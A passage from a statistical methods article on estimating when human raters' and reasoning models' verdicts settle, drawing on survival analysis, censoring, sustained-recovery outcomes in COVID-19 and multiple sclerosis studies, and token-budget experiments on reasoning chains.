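The average last observed reversal is therefore *B* − (1 − exp(−*rB*))/*r*. With *r* = 0.2, it depends on the budget like this:

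| Budget | Average last observed reversal | As a share of the budget | Quiet in the final quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 37% | 78% |
| 10 | 5.7 | 57% | 61% |
| 20 | 15.1 | 75% | 37% |
| 40 | 35.0 | 88% | 14% |

For the same raters and items, a researcher with a budget of 10 units might report that verdicts settle after about 6, while one with a budget of 20 might report 15. When the budget is large, the last reversal comes on average about 1/*r* before the budget runs out, which is 5 units here.

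The verdict at the end of the smaller study also barely predicts the verdict at the end of the larger one. With two categories and the same reversal rate in both directions, the verdicts at 10 and 20 units agree with probability (1 + exp(−4))/2, or about 51 percent.

If two groups have the same budget, comparing their last observed reversals mostly shows which group reverses more often. With a budget of 10, the last observed reversal averages 7.5 if the reversal rate *r* is 0.4 and 0.9 if *r* is 0.02. Neither group's verdicts ever settle, but the second group's seem to settle almost immediately because they reverse only about once every 50 units.

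In the table, the share of quiet endings falls as the budget grows, which would alert a researcher who tried several budgets. If the hazard is instead constant per doubling of effort, the share is the same at every budget, even though reversals never stop. The final quarter of any budget covers about 0.4 doublings, so with a 10 percent hazard per doubling, 96 percent of trajectories have quiet endings whether the budget is 32 minutes or 32 hours.

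Treating the stretch without reversals at the end of a trajectory as permanent makes verdicts look more stable than they are, while leaving it out makes them look less stable. Schiopu-Kratina, Liu and colleagues (2021) call the latter bias length bias in *Estimation for recurrent events through conditional estimating equations*.

### A settling curve that always reaches zero

Survival functions are usually plotted as Kaplan–Meier curves. Such a curve starts at 100 percent and falls as events occur (*KoMbine*, 2025). For first reversals of the invented verdicts, the curve levels off at three eighths.

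If the same curve is drawn for settling, with each trajectory's last observed reversal as the event, its shape depends on when the study stops. P1, Q1 and Q2 never reverse, so they count as settled from the start, and the curve begins at five eighths. It then falls by one eighth at each of the five later levels and reaches zero at 32 minutes. If the study had stopped at 16 minutes, the curve would have reached zero there, and Q4 would have counted as settled at 8 minutes even though it reverses again at 32.

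The curve reaches zero whatever the truth is. By the end of the study, the analyst can always tell whether a trajectory has a latest recorded reversal or none at all. So every trajectory has an event at or before the budget, and none is censored.

In the constant-rate example, the share of verdicts that look settled by effort *x* is exp(−*r*(*B* − *x*)). It depends only on the distance to the end of the study:

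| Effort | Apparently settled, budget 10 | Apparently settled, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 37% | 5% |
| 10 | 100% | 14% |
| 15 | – | 37% |
| 20 | – | 100% |

The last observed reversals cluster near the maximum budget. With *r* = 0.2 and a budget of 10 or 20, half of the trajectories have their last observed reversal in the final 3.5 units. Few would reverse that late if most verdicts had settled early, so the clustering is one clue that they had not.

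Treating the trajectories with no reversals as censored at 32 minutes makes the curve worse. It then levels off at three eighths, and the three steadiest trajectories are counted as the ones that failed to settle.

Strictly, all eight trajectories are censored at 32 minutes, since nobody has seen any of their last reversals. The data then contain no events, and the curve stays at 100 percent. Kaplan–Meier estimation also requires knowing which trajectories are at risk at each level, but at 8 minutes, for example, nobody can say which ones haven't yet had their last reversal.

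### Recovery that lasts until the trial ends

Medical researchers face this problem when they study recoveries that may not last. *Inhaled budesonide for COVID-19 in people at high risk of complications* (Yu, Bafadhel and colleagues, 2021) describes a British trial in which patients kept a daily symptom diary for 28 days. One of its two main outcomes was the time to the first reported recovery, which is a stopping time. A secondary outcome was the time to *sustained* recovery, meaning the date a patient first reported recovery and then remained well until day 28. The researchers planned to analyze this secondary outcome with a Cox model, a standard survival regression.

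Under this definition, a patient who recovers on day 5 has to stay well for 23 more days, but a patient who recovers on day 27 has to stay well for only one. A longer trial would disqualify some of the late recoveries. The comparison between treatments is more reliable than the recovery times, because both groups were followed for the same 28 days. The trial also recorded whether patients recovered by day 14 and stayed well until day 28. That outcome requires every recovered patient to stay well for at least two weeks, but it can't give a recovery time for anyone who takes longer than 14 days to recover.

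The length of follow-up usually varies between patients in studies of multiple sclerosis, a disease in which disability can worsen and then partly improve. *Neurofilament Light Chain Concentration in the Prediction of Treatment Response* counts a worsening only if it lasts for the rest of the recorded follow-up. *The impact of age on efficacy and safety of disease modifying treatment* similarly requires it to last until the last available disability score. Both also set a minimum duration. Under either rule, a worsening from years earlier can stop counting if the patient has improved at one more clinic visit.

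Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent progression independent of relapse activity in multiple sclerosis*, followed 4,713 patients whose disability had worsened without a relapse. They called the worsening persistent if the patient hadn't improved by the end of follow-up, which was the case for 68 percent of patients. The other 32 percent improved after a median of 2.6 years.

A quarter of those who improved did so within 1.7 years and three quarters within 4.3 years. If everyone's follow-up had ended 1.7 years after the worsening, about 92 percent of cases would have looked persistent, compared with 84 percent at 2.6 years and 76 percent at 4.3. These estimates ignore differences in how long the researchers followed each patient. There is no evidence in these figures that the share would stop falling at 68 percent, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have improved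 after their records ended.

Their analysis of what predicts improvement avoids the problem, because it treats patients who haven't improved as censored. But they also sorted patients into persistent and non-persistent groups, and found that the rate of progression to severe disability was 81 percent lower in the non-persistent group. Some of that difference probably comes from the sorting itself, since a patient who gets steadily worse has little chance to record an improvement. A verdict study would make a similar mistake if it sorted verdicts by whether they later reversed and then reported that the unreversed ones agreed better with the final verdict.

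### Waiting for several quiet levels

A common alternative is to call a verdict settled after *w* recorded levels in a row without a reversal. The researcher can tell when this happens, so a survival curve can legitimately use it as the event. *Time to Sustained Recovery Among Outpatients With COVID-19 Receiving Montelukast vs Placebo* similarly dates recovery to the third consecutive day without symptoms. The design paper for the same set of trials, *ACTIV-6*, describes this definition as consistent with guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. In most of the trials pooled in *Passive immunotherapy for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*, patients counted as recovered after 14 consecutive days at home or at their previous level of care, and follow-up lasted 90 days.

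The event can occur before recovery is permanent. *Recurrence of Symptoms Following a 2-Day Symptom Free Period in Patients* (Smith, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined daily diaries from 158 people with untreated COVID-19. For two consecutive days, 108 people had none of 13 symptoms, but 48 of them (44 percent) had symptoms again by day 28. Most of the returning symptoms were mild. Requiring three symptom-free days would probably work better. The 44 percent is likely to be an underestimate, because people who became symptom-free in the fourth week had little time left to relapse.

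Suppose a verdict has a 20 percent hazard of reversing at every level, so it never settles. The chance of *w* quiet levels in a row, meaning levels without a reversal, is (1 − *h*)^*w*, which is 51 percent for three levels and 26 percent for six. A stricter rule therefore produces fewer false declarations that a verdict has settled, but the declarations it does produce are no more reliable. After either three or six quiet levels, the verdict still has a 20 percent chance of reversing at the next level and a 49 percent chance of reversing within the next three. False declarations also become more likely as the study gets longer, and with the three-level rule, 96 percent of trajectories qualify as settled within ten steps.

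Waiting longer helps when trajectories differ in their hazard. In the earlier mixture of changeable and steady trajectories, the average hazard is 12 percent after three levels without a reversal and 7 percent after six. It can't fall below 5 percent, the hazard of the steady trajectories, however long the researcher waits.

*Defining reliable disability outcomes in multiple sclerosis* (Kalincik, Cutter and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence on how much a longer wait helps. It compares 48 definitions of lasting disability in the records of 16,636 patients. With one of the most stable sets of criteria, 30 percent of the worsenings that had lasted 3 months reversed within five years, compared with 26 percent of those that had lasted 6 months, 20 percent at 12 months and 11 percent at 24 months.

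Part of this decline is automatic, because the five years appear to run from the worsening. A case that has already lasted 24 months has only three years left in which to reverse. If the rate that produced the 30 percent were constant, the other three figures would be about 29, 26 and 20 percent. The observed figures fall faster, which suggests that the longer wait filters out temporary changes, either because patients differ or because improvement becomes less likely with time. Whether verdicts behave the same way is unknown, but a similar comparison of several values of *w* would help to find out.

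The choice of rule matters a great deal in these data, where fewer than a fifth of all the worsenings met all 48 definitions. Patients who visited more often had more recorded worsenings and improvements. The median gap between visits was 6.6 months, and Kalincik and colleagues warn that trials with visits every 3 months would probably find that fewer worsenings last. A rule based on quiet levels has the same weakness, because it depends on how the levels are spaced. On the doubling schedule, two quiet levels that end at 4 minutes cover 3 minutes of work, and two that end at 32 minutes cover 24.

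### Verdicts too close to the budget to confirm

Suppose we apply a two-level rule to the invented trajectories. P1, Q1, Q2 and Q4 qualify at 4 minutes, P2 at 8, Q3 at 16 and P3 at 32. Q4 is a false positive, because it reverses at 8 minutes and again at 32. (If rater Q had stopped at 4 minutes, though, the verdict would have been reject, the same as at 32. A false declaration doesn't always produce a different answer.)

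P4 never qualifies because it reverses at 16 minutes, when only one level remains. Under this rule, no verdict that reverses after 8 minutes can qualify before the study ends, so the statement "all confirmed verdicts had settled by 8 minutes" would be true of any data with these levels.

Counting trajectories like P4 as unsettled underestimates how many would qualify as settled with more time, and dropping them removes those that change late. *BRAIN-TIME*, a framework for research on recovery from addiction, recommends treating a sustained recovery as censored if it hasn't been shown by the end of the study, without assigning an arbitrary final value. The analyst can also report a range. Kalincik and colleagues calculated a maximum rate by including every worsening that had lasted until the end of follow-up but hadn't had time to meet the definition. For the invented data, the range is seven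 to eight out of eight.

Censoring handles P4 correctly, but the curve still estimates the time to two quiet levels and doesn't reflect Q4's later reversals. A better summary treats being quiet as a state that a trajectory can leave. To account for patients who recover and later die, *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* similarly suggests reporting the probability of being alive after recovery at each point in time. For verdicts, we can count the trajectories at each level whose two most recent steps were both quiet. The counts are four at 4 minutes, four at 8, five at 16 and six at 32, whereas the running total of trajectories that have ever qualified goes from four to five, six and seven over the same levels. Because the running total can never fall, only the count of currently quiet trajectories would show a wave of late reversals.

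### Extending the budget for a random sample

The most direct check is to extend the follow-up. Moestrup, Zucco and colleagues (2021), in *Sustained Recovery in Patients Admitted to Hospital With COVID-19*, argued that 28 days of follow-up can be too short and followed patients for 91. Extending every trajectory is expensive and unnecessary. Kalincik and colleagues note that most modern multiple sclerosis trials already have an extension study, which researchers could use to check whether a worsening seen during the trial lasts 12 or 24 months.

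In a verdict study, the researcher can extend a random sample of the trajectories. Suppose a study has 1,000 trajectories of 32 minutes each, or 533 hours of work. Extending 100 of them to 128 minutes adds two doublings of effort and takes another 160 hours. (Raising a reasoning model's token cap from 4,096 to 16,384 also adds two doublings.) If 12 of the 100 verdicts reverse during the extension, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share that would reverse in the full study is about 7 to 20 percent. If none reverse, the true share could still be as high as 3 percent.

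The choice of which cases to extend has to be random, because extending only the doubtful ones would overestimate how often verdicts reverse, and extending only the apparently settled ones would underestimate it. Researchers can extend a larger share of the late changers than of the others, as long as the analysis weights them accordingly. Raters shouldn't learn which items will continue until they have given the 32-minute verdict, or they may pace themselves differently. The extension can show how many verdicts reverse between 32 and 128 minutes, but not how many would reverse after that.

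### Pretending the budget was smaller

Another check needs no new data. The analyst discards all verdicts above some effort level, repeats the analysis as if the study had ended there, and compares the results for several such budgets. If every reversal came in the first 5 units of effort, the average effort at the last observed reversal would be the same for budgets of 10, 20 and 40. If that average keeps rising with the budget, it mainly reflects how much effort the study allowed.

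For the eight invented trajectories, the average time of the last reversal is 1.5 minutes with a 4-minute budget, 3.8 with 8, 4.8 with 16 and 7.8 with 32. The rise from 4.8 to 7.8 comes entirely from Q4, so it isn't strong evidence, but the averages show no sign of a plateau. Any claimed share of settled verdicts should also be checked at several budgets. Comparing the verdicts an analyst would have called settled at 8 minutes with what happened at 16 and 32 gives an actual error rate for the rule over that range.

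Another check compares when each trajectory's last reversal occurs with when it would be expected, given the total number of reversals. If a trajectory reverses *k* times at a constant rate, each reversal is equally likely to fall anywhere in the budget, and the last one falls on average *k*/(*k* + 1) of the way through. That is halfway for one reversal and three quarters of the way for three. The formula doesn't depend on the rate, so lasting differences between raters or items don't affect the comparison. If the last reversals come much earlier than this, reversals are becoming rarer as effort rises. The check assumes that one reversal doesn't make the next more or less likely.

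When verdicts come at a few fixed levels, the expected position of the last reversal changes slightly, to *k*(*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1) for *n* steps. The five invented trajectories that reverse have their last observed reversals at steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, an average of 3.0. A constant hazard per doubling predicts 3.7. The observed average is earlier, as it would be if verdicts were settling, but chance could easily produce this difference with so few trajectories.

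### Reporting the rate near the budget

A study can avoid most of these problems by reporting the share of verdicts that reversed in the last doubling of effort, rather than the share that had settled. Suppose 40 of 1,000 verdicts reverse between 16 and 32 minutes. The study can report that 4 percent reversed in that interval without assuming anything about what would happen with more time. Reporting that 96 percent had settled would assume that the other 960 verdicts wouldn't reverse at 64 minutes or beyond.

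The rate should include every trajectory, even those that have reversed before, and it needs a margin of error. For a rate of 40 in 1,000, the 95 percent interval is roughly 3 to 5 percent if the verdicts are independent, and wider if the same raters or items appear many times. In the invented data, one of eight verdicts reversed in each of the last two doublings. The pooled rate of 12.5 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 38 percent, even if we treat the 16 steps as independent.

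Giving the rate per doubling also lets readers apply it to their own plans. Someone who might at most double the effort again can use the 4 percent rate almost directly, if the next doubling resembles the last. Over ten more doublings, a steady 4 percent rate would mean that a third of verdicts reverse at least once, but the tenth doubling would end after 546 hours of work on a single item. The rates for the two or three doublings before the last also belong in the report, because they show whether the rate has been falling. A fall from 16 percent to 8 and then 4 gives more reason to expect few further reversals than three doublings at 4 percent each.

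## Raters who stop before the budget runs out

Every invented trajectory so far runs for the full 32 minutes, but in ordinary work raters decide when to stop. A person might close the file after three minutes, and a reasoning model might finish its chain of thought after 900 of the 4,096 tokens it could have used. In both cases the later verdicts are missing because the rater stopped, rather than because the budget ran out.

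Statisticians call it administrative censoring when the study itself ends the observation. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* simulates it separately from patients who drop out along the way. If the researcher stops every rater at 32 minutes, the cutoff does not depend on how any verdict was going. Censoring that is unrelated to the exposure and the outcome need not cause bias, according to *Cohort and Case–Control Studies*. A two-hour limit on a whole session is more likely to cause bias, because a rater who lingers over hard items runs out of time on the last ones.

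Stopping by choice usually differs from running out of budget. *D‐optimal designs for multiarm trials with dropouts* distinguishes random drop-out, which depends only on the observed data, from informative drop-out, which depends on unobserved measurements. For a rater who stops at 4 minutes, the unobserved measurement is the verdict they would have given at 8. Stopping is informative if its timing is related to how likely the rater was to change their verdict by then.

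### Why raters stop

Some raters stop because they feel sure, and their verdicts are probably less likely than most to reverse. Others stop out of boredom, whether or not their verdicts are sound. Others stop because they are stuck. They may have gone back and forth for some time, and the data contain whichever verdict they held when they gave up.

Even a perfectly sensible rater's stopping is informative. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, uses a rule from research on rational thinking, under which an agent does another unit of work if

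E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ) | *s*ₜ] > *κ*

Here *s*ₜ is the agent's state after *t* units of work, *V* is the expected value of stopping with the best answer available in that state, and *κ* is the penalty for another unit of work. More work can add value by overturning a wrong verdict, so a rater who follows the rule tends to stop when a worthwhile reversal looks unlikely. But if *κ* is high, for example because the rater has 200 more items to judge, the rater may stop while a reversal is still quite likely.

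We can't tell from the verdicts alone why the raters stopped. Suppose 1,000 trajectories reach 8 minutes, the raters stop work on 600 of them, and 100 of the other 400 reverse by 16 minutes. If the raters stopped because they were confident, perhaps 5 percent of the 600 would also have reversed, and the hazard for the whole group would be 13 percent. If they stopped because they were stuck, perhaps 40 percent would have reversed, and the same data would correspond to a hazard of 34 percent.

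With an answer key, researchers can at least check whether finished and unfinished work differ in quality. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished on its own on 113 problems and got 96.5 percent of them right. It reached the limit before finishing on the other 87 and got 11.5 percent of those right. Difficulty can't explain the whole gap, because on the hardest third of the problems, all 18 finished runs were correct and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong.

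Some of those failures are probably missing answers, because the chain was cut off before the model stated one. How such chains are scored can greatly affect the results. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* continued a model's reasoning from the same 12 points in two ways. When chains without an answer were counted as wrong, 16 percent of the continuations succeeded. When every chain had to answer at the cutoff, half succeeded, even with a smaller token allowance. A study should therefore ask for a verdict whenever it cuts a rater off.

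### Two questions about a finished trajectory

A researcher may want to know what verdict raters reach when they are free to stop, which is the relevant question for an employer whose raters will work at their own pace. Anyone who wants to know whether a quick verdict would survive more work needs to ask instead what verdict raters would reach if made to continue.

If the question is how often verdicts reverse when raters are free to stop, a rater's verdict is final once they stop, and their trajectory stays in the denominator at every later effort level. If the question is how often verdicts would reverse if raters had to continue, the trajectory is censored when the rater stops. It then leaves the risk set, and the analyst estimates the hazard from the raters who are still working. That estimate is right only if the raters who stopped would have reversed as often as raters with the same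 history who continued.

The invented data show how much the two treatments can differ. Suppose P and Q stop work on an item once their verdict has stayed the same for two levels in a row. They then finish P1, Q1, Q2 and Q4 at 4 minutes, P2 at 8 and Q3 at 16. The last three columns give the chance of any reversal at each level.

| Level | Still working | Reversals among them | Finished verdicts final | Finished verdicts censored | Everyone made to continue |
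|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 8 | 2 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| 4 min | 8 | 2 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| 8 min | 4 | 2 | 2/8 | 2/4 | 3/8 |
| 16 min | 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 32 min | 2 | 0 | 0/8 | 0/2 | 1/8 |

Treating finished verdicts as final gives the correct hazard for raters who are free to stop. Neither that nor treating them as censored reproduces the last column. At 8 minutes, the "final" hazard is too low because rater Q stopped work on item 4 just before they would have switched to accept. The "censored" hazard is too high because verdicts P1, Q1 and Q2 would not have changed. At 32 minutes, both hazards are zero, so both miss Q4's switch back to reject.

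In all eight trajectories, the final verdict is the same whether the raters stop early or continue, and stopping early takes 104 minutes of work instead of 256. This agreement is partly luck, because the two versions of Q4 would have ended on different verdicts if the full study had lasted 16 minutes.

### The answer now and the eventual answer

The closest measurements of the effect of continuing come from reasoning models. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* compares two probabilities at the same point in a chain of reasoning. One is the chance that the model would be correct if it had to answer now, which the researchers call its "commitment". The other is the chance that its eventual answer will be correct. The researchers call this second probability the "verdict", but "forecast" avoids confusion with a rater's judgment.

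Stopping now is better when the current answer is more likely to be right than the final one. Suppose two chains each have a 50 percent chance of ending correct, but the current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right in the first and a 25 percent chance in the second. Stopping raises the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first chain and lowers it by 25 in the second, although the forecast for the final answer is the same in both.

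Let *π*ₜ be the probability that the current answer is correct at step *t*, Φₜ the forecast, and *b*ₜ the expected change in *π* over the next step. Then

*π*ₜ − Φₜ = −E[*b*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁ + … ]

where the sum runs to the end of the chain. The two probabilities have to meet there, because the current answer is then the final answer. The gap between them at any earlier point is therefore what the current answer still stands to lose or gain.

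Even a perfect forecast of whether a chain will end correct can't reveal this gap on its own. The forecast is what mathematicians call a martingale: it already accounts for what further reasoning is likely to do, so nobody who has seen the chain so far can predict whether it will next go up or down. It can hold steady while the current answer gets worse, so software that makes such forecasts can't decide when to stop unless it also estimates the accuracy of the current answer.

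The researchers used a misleading hint to separate a model's chance of being right if it stops now from its chance if it continues. At 90 points where a small model held a correct answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed to find an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was then right 32.2 percent of the time when it had to answer at once and 93.6 percent of the time when it could continue, compared with 94.4 percent without the hint. Recording its answer just after the hint would often have captured a reversal that the model was about to undo.

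The main experiment ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 367 problems from the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. The model produced one reasoning chain of up to 4,096 tokens for each problem. Every 512 tokens, the researchers copied the chain, ended the reasoning in the copy, and asked for an answer. This is the copying design suggested earlier.

The weakness of this design is that the copy may not be ready to answer, so its "current answer" depends partly on how the researcher asks for it. When the researchers closed the reasoning in 160 copies without supplying the opening words of an answer, 69 percent gave no answer. In the rest, the answer and the one from the standard procedure were either both correct or both incorrect 85.7 percent of the time.

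### Which chains remain

Accuracy often seems to fall at long budgets, which *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes as overthinking. But a curve that averages only over the chains still running at each budget can fall even when no answer gets worse. For example, if three of four chains hold a correct answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75 percent to 50.

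*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* gives an identity that separates the two effects. Let *A*(*T*) be 1 if a chain's current answer at budget *T* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *M*(*T*) be the average over the chains still running at *T*. For a later budget *T*′:

*M*(*T*′) − *M*(*T*) = E[*A*(*T*′) − *A*(*T*) | running at *T*′] + (E[*A*(*T*) | running at *T*′] − E[*A*(*T*) | running at *T*])

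The first term compares the same chains at two budgets. The second compares two groups of chains at the same budget, so it captures the effect of some chains having finished. The identity always holds, because the right-hand side only adds and subtracts the earlier accuracy of the chains that remain. These are the results for the 1.5B model, with changes in percentage points:

| Budget in tokens | Chains still running | Accuracy among them | Change within the same chains | Change in which chains remain |
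|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 270 | 56.7% | – | – |
| 2,560 | 222 | 51.8% | +3.6 | −8.5 |
| 3,072 | 192 | 50.0% | +2.1 | −3.9 |
| 3,584 | 172 | 50.6% | +3.5 | −2.9 |
| 4,096 | 151 | 48.3% | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| *Total change* | | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |

Accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points, even though the answers within those chains improved by 8.5 points (95 percent interval 2.1 to 14.5). The chains that finished early were disproportionately correct, and their leaving the unfinished group lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points.

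The 8.5-point total adds up the changes in four groups of chains, each smaller than the one before, so it doesn't measure the improvement of any single set. The groups differ because each row follows only the chains that lasted to the end of its interval. The total is also net of losses, since 40 of the 367 chains went from a correct answer to a wrong one at some checkpoint, though most had recovered by the end.

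The researchers also found a positive within-chain effect and a negative composition effect in ten other combinations of model, problem set, numerical precision and budget. In one of them, with the newer Qwen3.5-2B, accuracy among unfinished chains rose by 7.1 points, so the curve doesn't always fall.

Mixing chains that stopped on their own with chains that the cap cut off also exaggerates how much accuracy falls with length. Across all of the 1.5B model's chains, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, but among chains that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points.

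The same arithmetic works for verdicts with no answer key if "accept" replaces "correct". In the invented data with early stopping, the acceptance rate among unfinished trajectories rises by 37.5 points, from three in eight at 4 minutes to three in four at 8 minutes. The four trajectories still in progress at 8 minutes go from one accept to three, which raises the rate by 50 points. Losing the other four lowers it by 12.5 points.

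### Correct answers that the model loses

The identity gives only the balance of gains and losses. To measure losses directly, the researchers took every chain from the 1.5B model that had held a correct answer at or before 2,048 tokens, regardless of how it ended, and went back to the first checkpoint where it did. They continued the reasoning four times from each of these 379 checkpoints. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average (interval 2.2 to 5.2). Every answer was correct at the start, so accuracy could only fall, and the figure leaves out the wrong answers that further reasoning would have corrected.

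The losses were concentrated in a few points and problems. The model kept its answer in all four continuations from 348 of the 379 points, and lost it at least twice from only 13. When the researchers ran eight new chains on each of the 367 problems, ten problems produced 40 percent of the chains that held a correct answer early and ended wrong. As with the earlier mixtures of stable and unstable items, the average rate describes few of the individual problems.

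The count of losses also depends on the recording interval. In a set of 240 chains, the researchers counted 5 that lost an early correct answer when they recorded every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and 7 when they recorded every 256. The two extra chains had held a correct answer only briefly, between two of the coarser recordings. The effect was larger for a 7B model, where lengthening the interval from 512 to 1,024 tokens cut the count from 9 to 3.

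Raising the cap to 16,384 tokens reduced the share of chains cut off from 44 percent to 11 percent. The share that lost an early correct answer rose from 2.5 percent to 3.3 percent, a difference of about three chains in 367 and well within the margin of error. Final accuracy rose from 75.7 percent to 80.9 percent. But the estimated improvement within chains beyond 4,096 tokens was 7.9 points, with an interval from −4.4 to +21.8, so the evidence that answers keep improving is weaker at long budgets.

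Stopping at the first sign of stability worked badly. One rule ended a chain as soon as two successive checkpoints gave the same answer. On 110 held-out test chains, it cut the average length from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but accuracy fell from 77.3 percent to 65.5 percent. Even a rule given the right answers improved accuracy by only 1.8 points over using the full budget.

In all these experiments, "continuing" means that the model reasons until it stops by itself or reaches the cap. The researchers never forced a finished chain to continue, and it is still unknown whether a finished answer would survive forced further work. The experiments also cover only mathematics with known answers and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they don't record switches from one wrong answer to another. A borderline item may have no right answer for a rater to return to after changing its verdict.

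### People who give up and models that carry on

Whether an early stop is a good or bad sign may depend on the kind of rater. Wang compared the length of successful and failed attempts by people and by reasoning models. The main data came from H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles with 4,091 human trials. Attempts have to be compared on the same puzzle, because hard puzzles take longer and more people fail them.

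On the same puzzle, successful human attempts took about 27 percent longer than failed ones. The models' successful reasoning traces were about 21 percent shorter than their failed ones. The human pattern has many exceptions. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people gave up quickly and others failed despite working hard.

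The contrast is less clear in the other two tasks. In INTUIT, which tests intuitive reasoning about short stories, the differences went in the same directions, but the human difference could be due to chance (*p* = .087). In Cortes, a test of relational reasoning, separate analyses found that successful attempts were longer for both people and models. A joint analysis of the shared items still found a difference between people and models, but each model made only five to eight errors.

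Three features of the data limit what the contrast can show. Each model attempted each problem once, so the model result compares different models on the same puzzle, and a strong model that is both faster and more accurate would contribute to it. The human data have no participant identifiers, so we can't tell whether the same person does better when they persist. The outcome measured is correctness, and someone who gives up on a wrong answer wouldn't necessarily change it in another ten minutes.

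The same censoring assumption doesn't work for both people and models. An analyst who treats finished attempts as censored assumes that they were going about as well as unfinished ones. On H-ARC, that would make people who stopped early look better than they were and models that stopped early look worse. A study that includes both should estimate the relation between stopping and reversing separately for each.

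### Making a random subset continue

The most direct remedy is the random extension from the previous section, applied to trajectories that raters ended by choice. Medical researchers do something similar when patients drop out. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) covers 8,977 adults in an HIV program in western Kenya. Of these, 3,624 were classed as dropouts, including anyone outreach workers had looked for after a missed visit. The workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and found 621.

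Estimated one-year mortality was 1.7 percent using only the deaths that the clinics already knew about, and 2.8 percent after adding those that outreach workers discovered. The second figure is still far too low, because each patient the workers traced also has to represent others they didn't trace. Weighting the traced patients accordingly raised the estimate to 9.2 or 9.9 percent, depending on the method.

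The same mistake is easy to make with verdicts. In the earlier example, raters stopped work on 600 of 1,000 trajectories, and 100 of the other 400 reversed. Suppose the researcher picks 60 of the 600 at random, makes the raters continue, and sees 12 reversals. Each of the 60 represents ten of the 600, so the 12 reversals represent 120. The estimated hazard is therefore 22 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 17 to 29 percent if the trajectories are independent. The mistake is to add 12 to 100 instead of 120, which gives a hazard of 11.2 percent.

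Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) set out two assumptions that this method needs in *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data*. Whether follow-up succeeds must be unrelated to the missing outcome once the analyst accounts for recorded characteristics, and every kind of case must have some chance of follow-up. Follow-up can fail even when cases are selected at random. The outreach workers in Kenya never located 522 of the patients they looked for, and those patients may have died at a different rate from those who were found. Raters who refuse to continue, or who spend eight minutes looking at the page without working on the case, would cause the same problem.

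In return, the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about why raters stopped. The researcher can also use the extra verdicts to test whether the stopping was informative. Levis and colleagues point out that this test is impossible with the original data alone.

Raters may take an order to continue as a hint that their verdict was wrong, so they should know in advance that the selection is random. The words used to make a model continue could have a similar effect. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, inserting a sentence in which the model admitted to an unspecified mistake made little difference. The model's final answer was correct 95.8 percent of the time with the sentence and 94.8 percent without it. But the researchers inserted the sentence while the model was still reasoning, on problems it had already answered correctly. A model that has finished judging a borderline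 item may be easier to sway.

Wang proposes a related experiment that randomly assigns token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem. This would measure how accuracy depends on the available computation, but it wouldn't fully answer the question about compulsion, because a model with a larger budget can still stop early.

### Joint models and bounds

If nobody can continue the finished trajectories, the analyst can model stopping and reversing together. In a simple version, each trajectory has a random effect *z*, its own tendency to change, which appears in both equations:

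log-odds of reversing at level *j* = *α*ⱼ + *z*

log-odds of stopping at level *j* = *β*ⱼ + *γz*

If *γ* is zero, stopping is unrelated to changeability. A negative *γ* means raters stop sooner on steady trajectories, as confident raters would, and a positive *γ* means they stop sooner on changeable ones, as stuck raters would.

For instance, in the earlier half-and-half mixture, changeable trajectories have a 40 percent hazard and steady ones have a 5 percent hazard. If raters stop on a tenth of the changeable trajectories and half of the steady ones, the hazard among those still in progress is 27.5 percent. The stopped ones would have reversed 10.8 percent of the time if raters had continued. The hazard for the whole group is 22.5 percent, which a joint model could recover if it correctly specified the link between stopping and changeability.

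*γ* is hard to estimate because it depends on the verdicts raters would have given had they continued. Other raters' work on the same items helps a little. If raters tend to stop early on items where everyone else keeps switching, they are probably giving up. But other raters' work doesn't reveal one rater's passing doubt about an item, so the estimate of *γ* depends largely on the assumed form of the model. The analyst should report the hazard for several plausible values of *γ*. Asking raters, when they stop, whether they are sure, stuck or tired would also help. If their answers account for most of the link between stopping and reversing, the analyst can compare raters who gave the same reason.

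The hazard can be bounded without a model. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, the 600 finished ones might all have stayed the same or all have reversed, so the hazard is between 10 and 70 percent. If we assume that raters who stopped were no more likely to reverse than those who went on, the upper limit falls to 25 percent. That assumption is plausible for raters who stop when they are sure, but not for those who stop when they are stuck. Making raters continue on only 60 of the finished trajectories gives an interval of 17 to 29 percent, and the researcher doesn't have to guess why they stopped.

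## Whether a verdict can be shown to have settled

The analyst needs a model of how verdicts settle to estimate the probability that a verdict has settled after a period without reversals at the end of its trajectory. The simplest candidate comes from experiments on memory.

### Learning all at once

In *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, Bower (1961) had 29 students memorize ten items, each a pair of consonants matched with the number 1 or 2. On each trial, a student saw the consonants, gave a number and then heard the right answer. In Bower's model, the student either knows an item or is guessing. An unknown item becomes known with probability *c* on each trial, whatever happened earlier, and from then on the student always gets it right.

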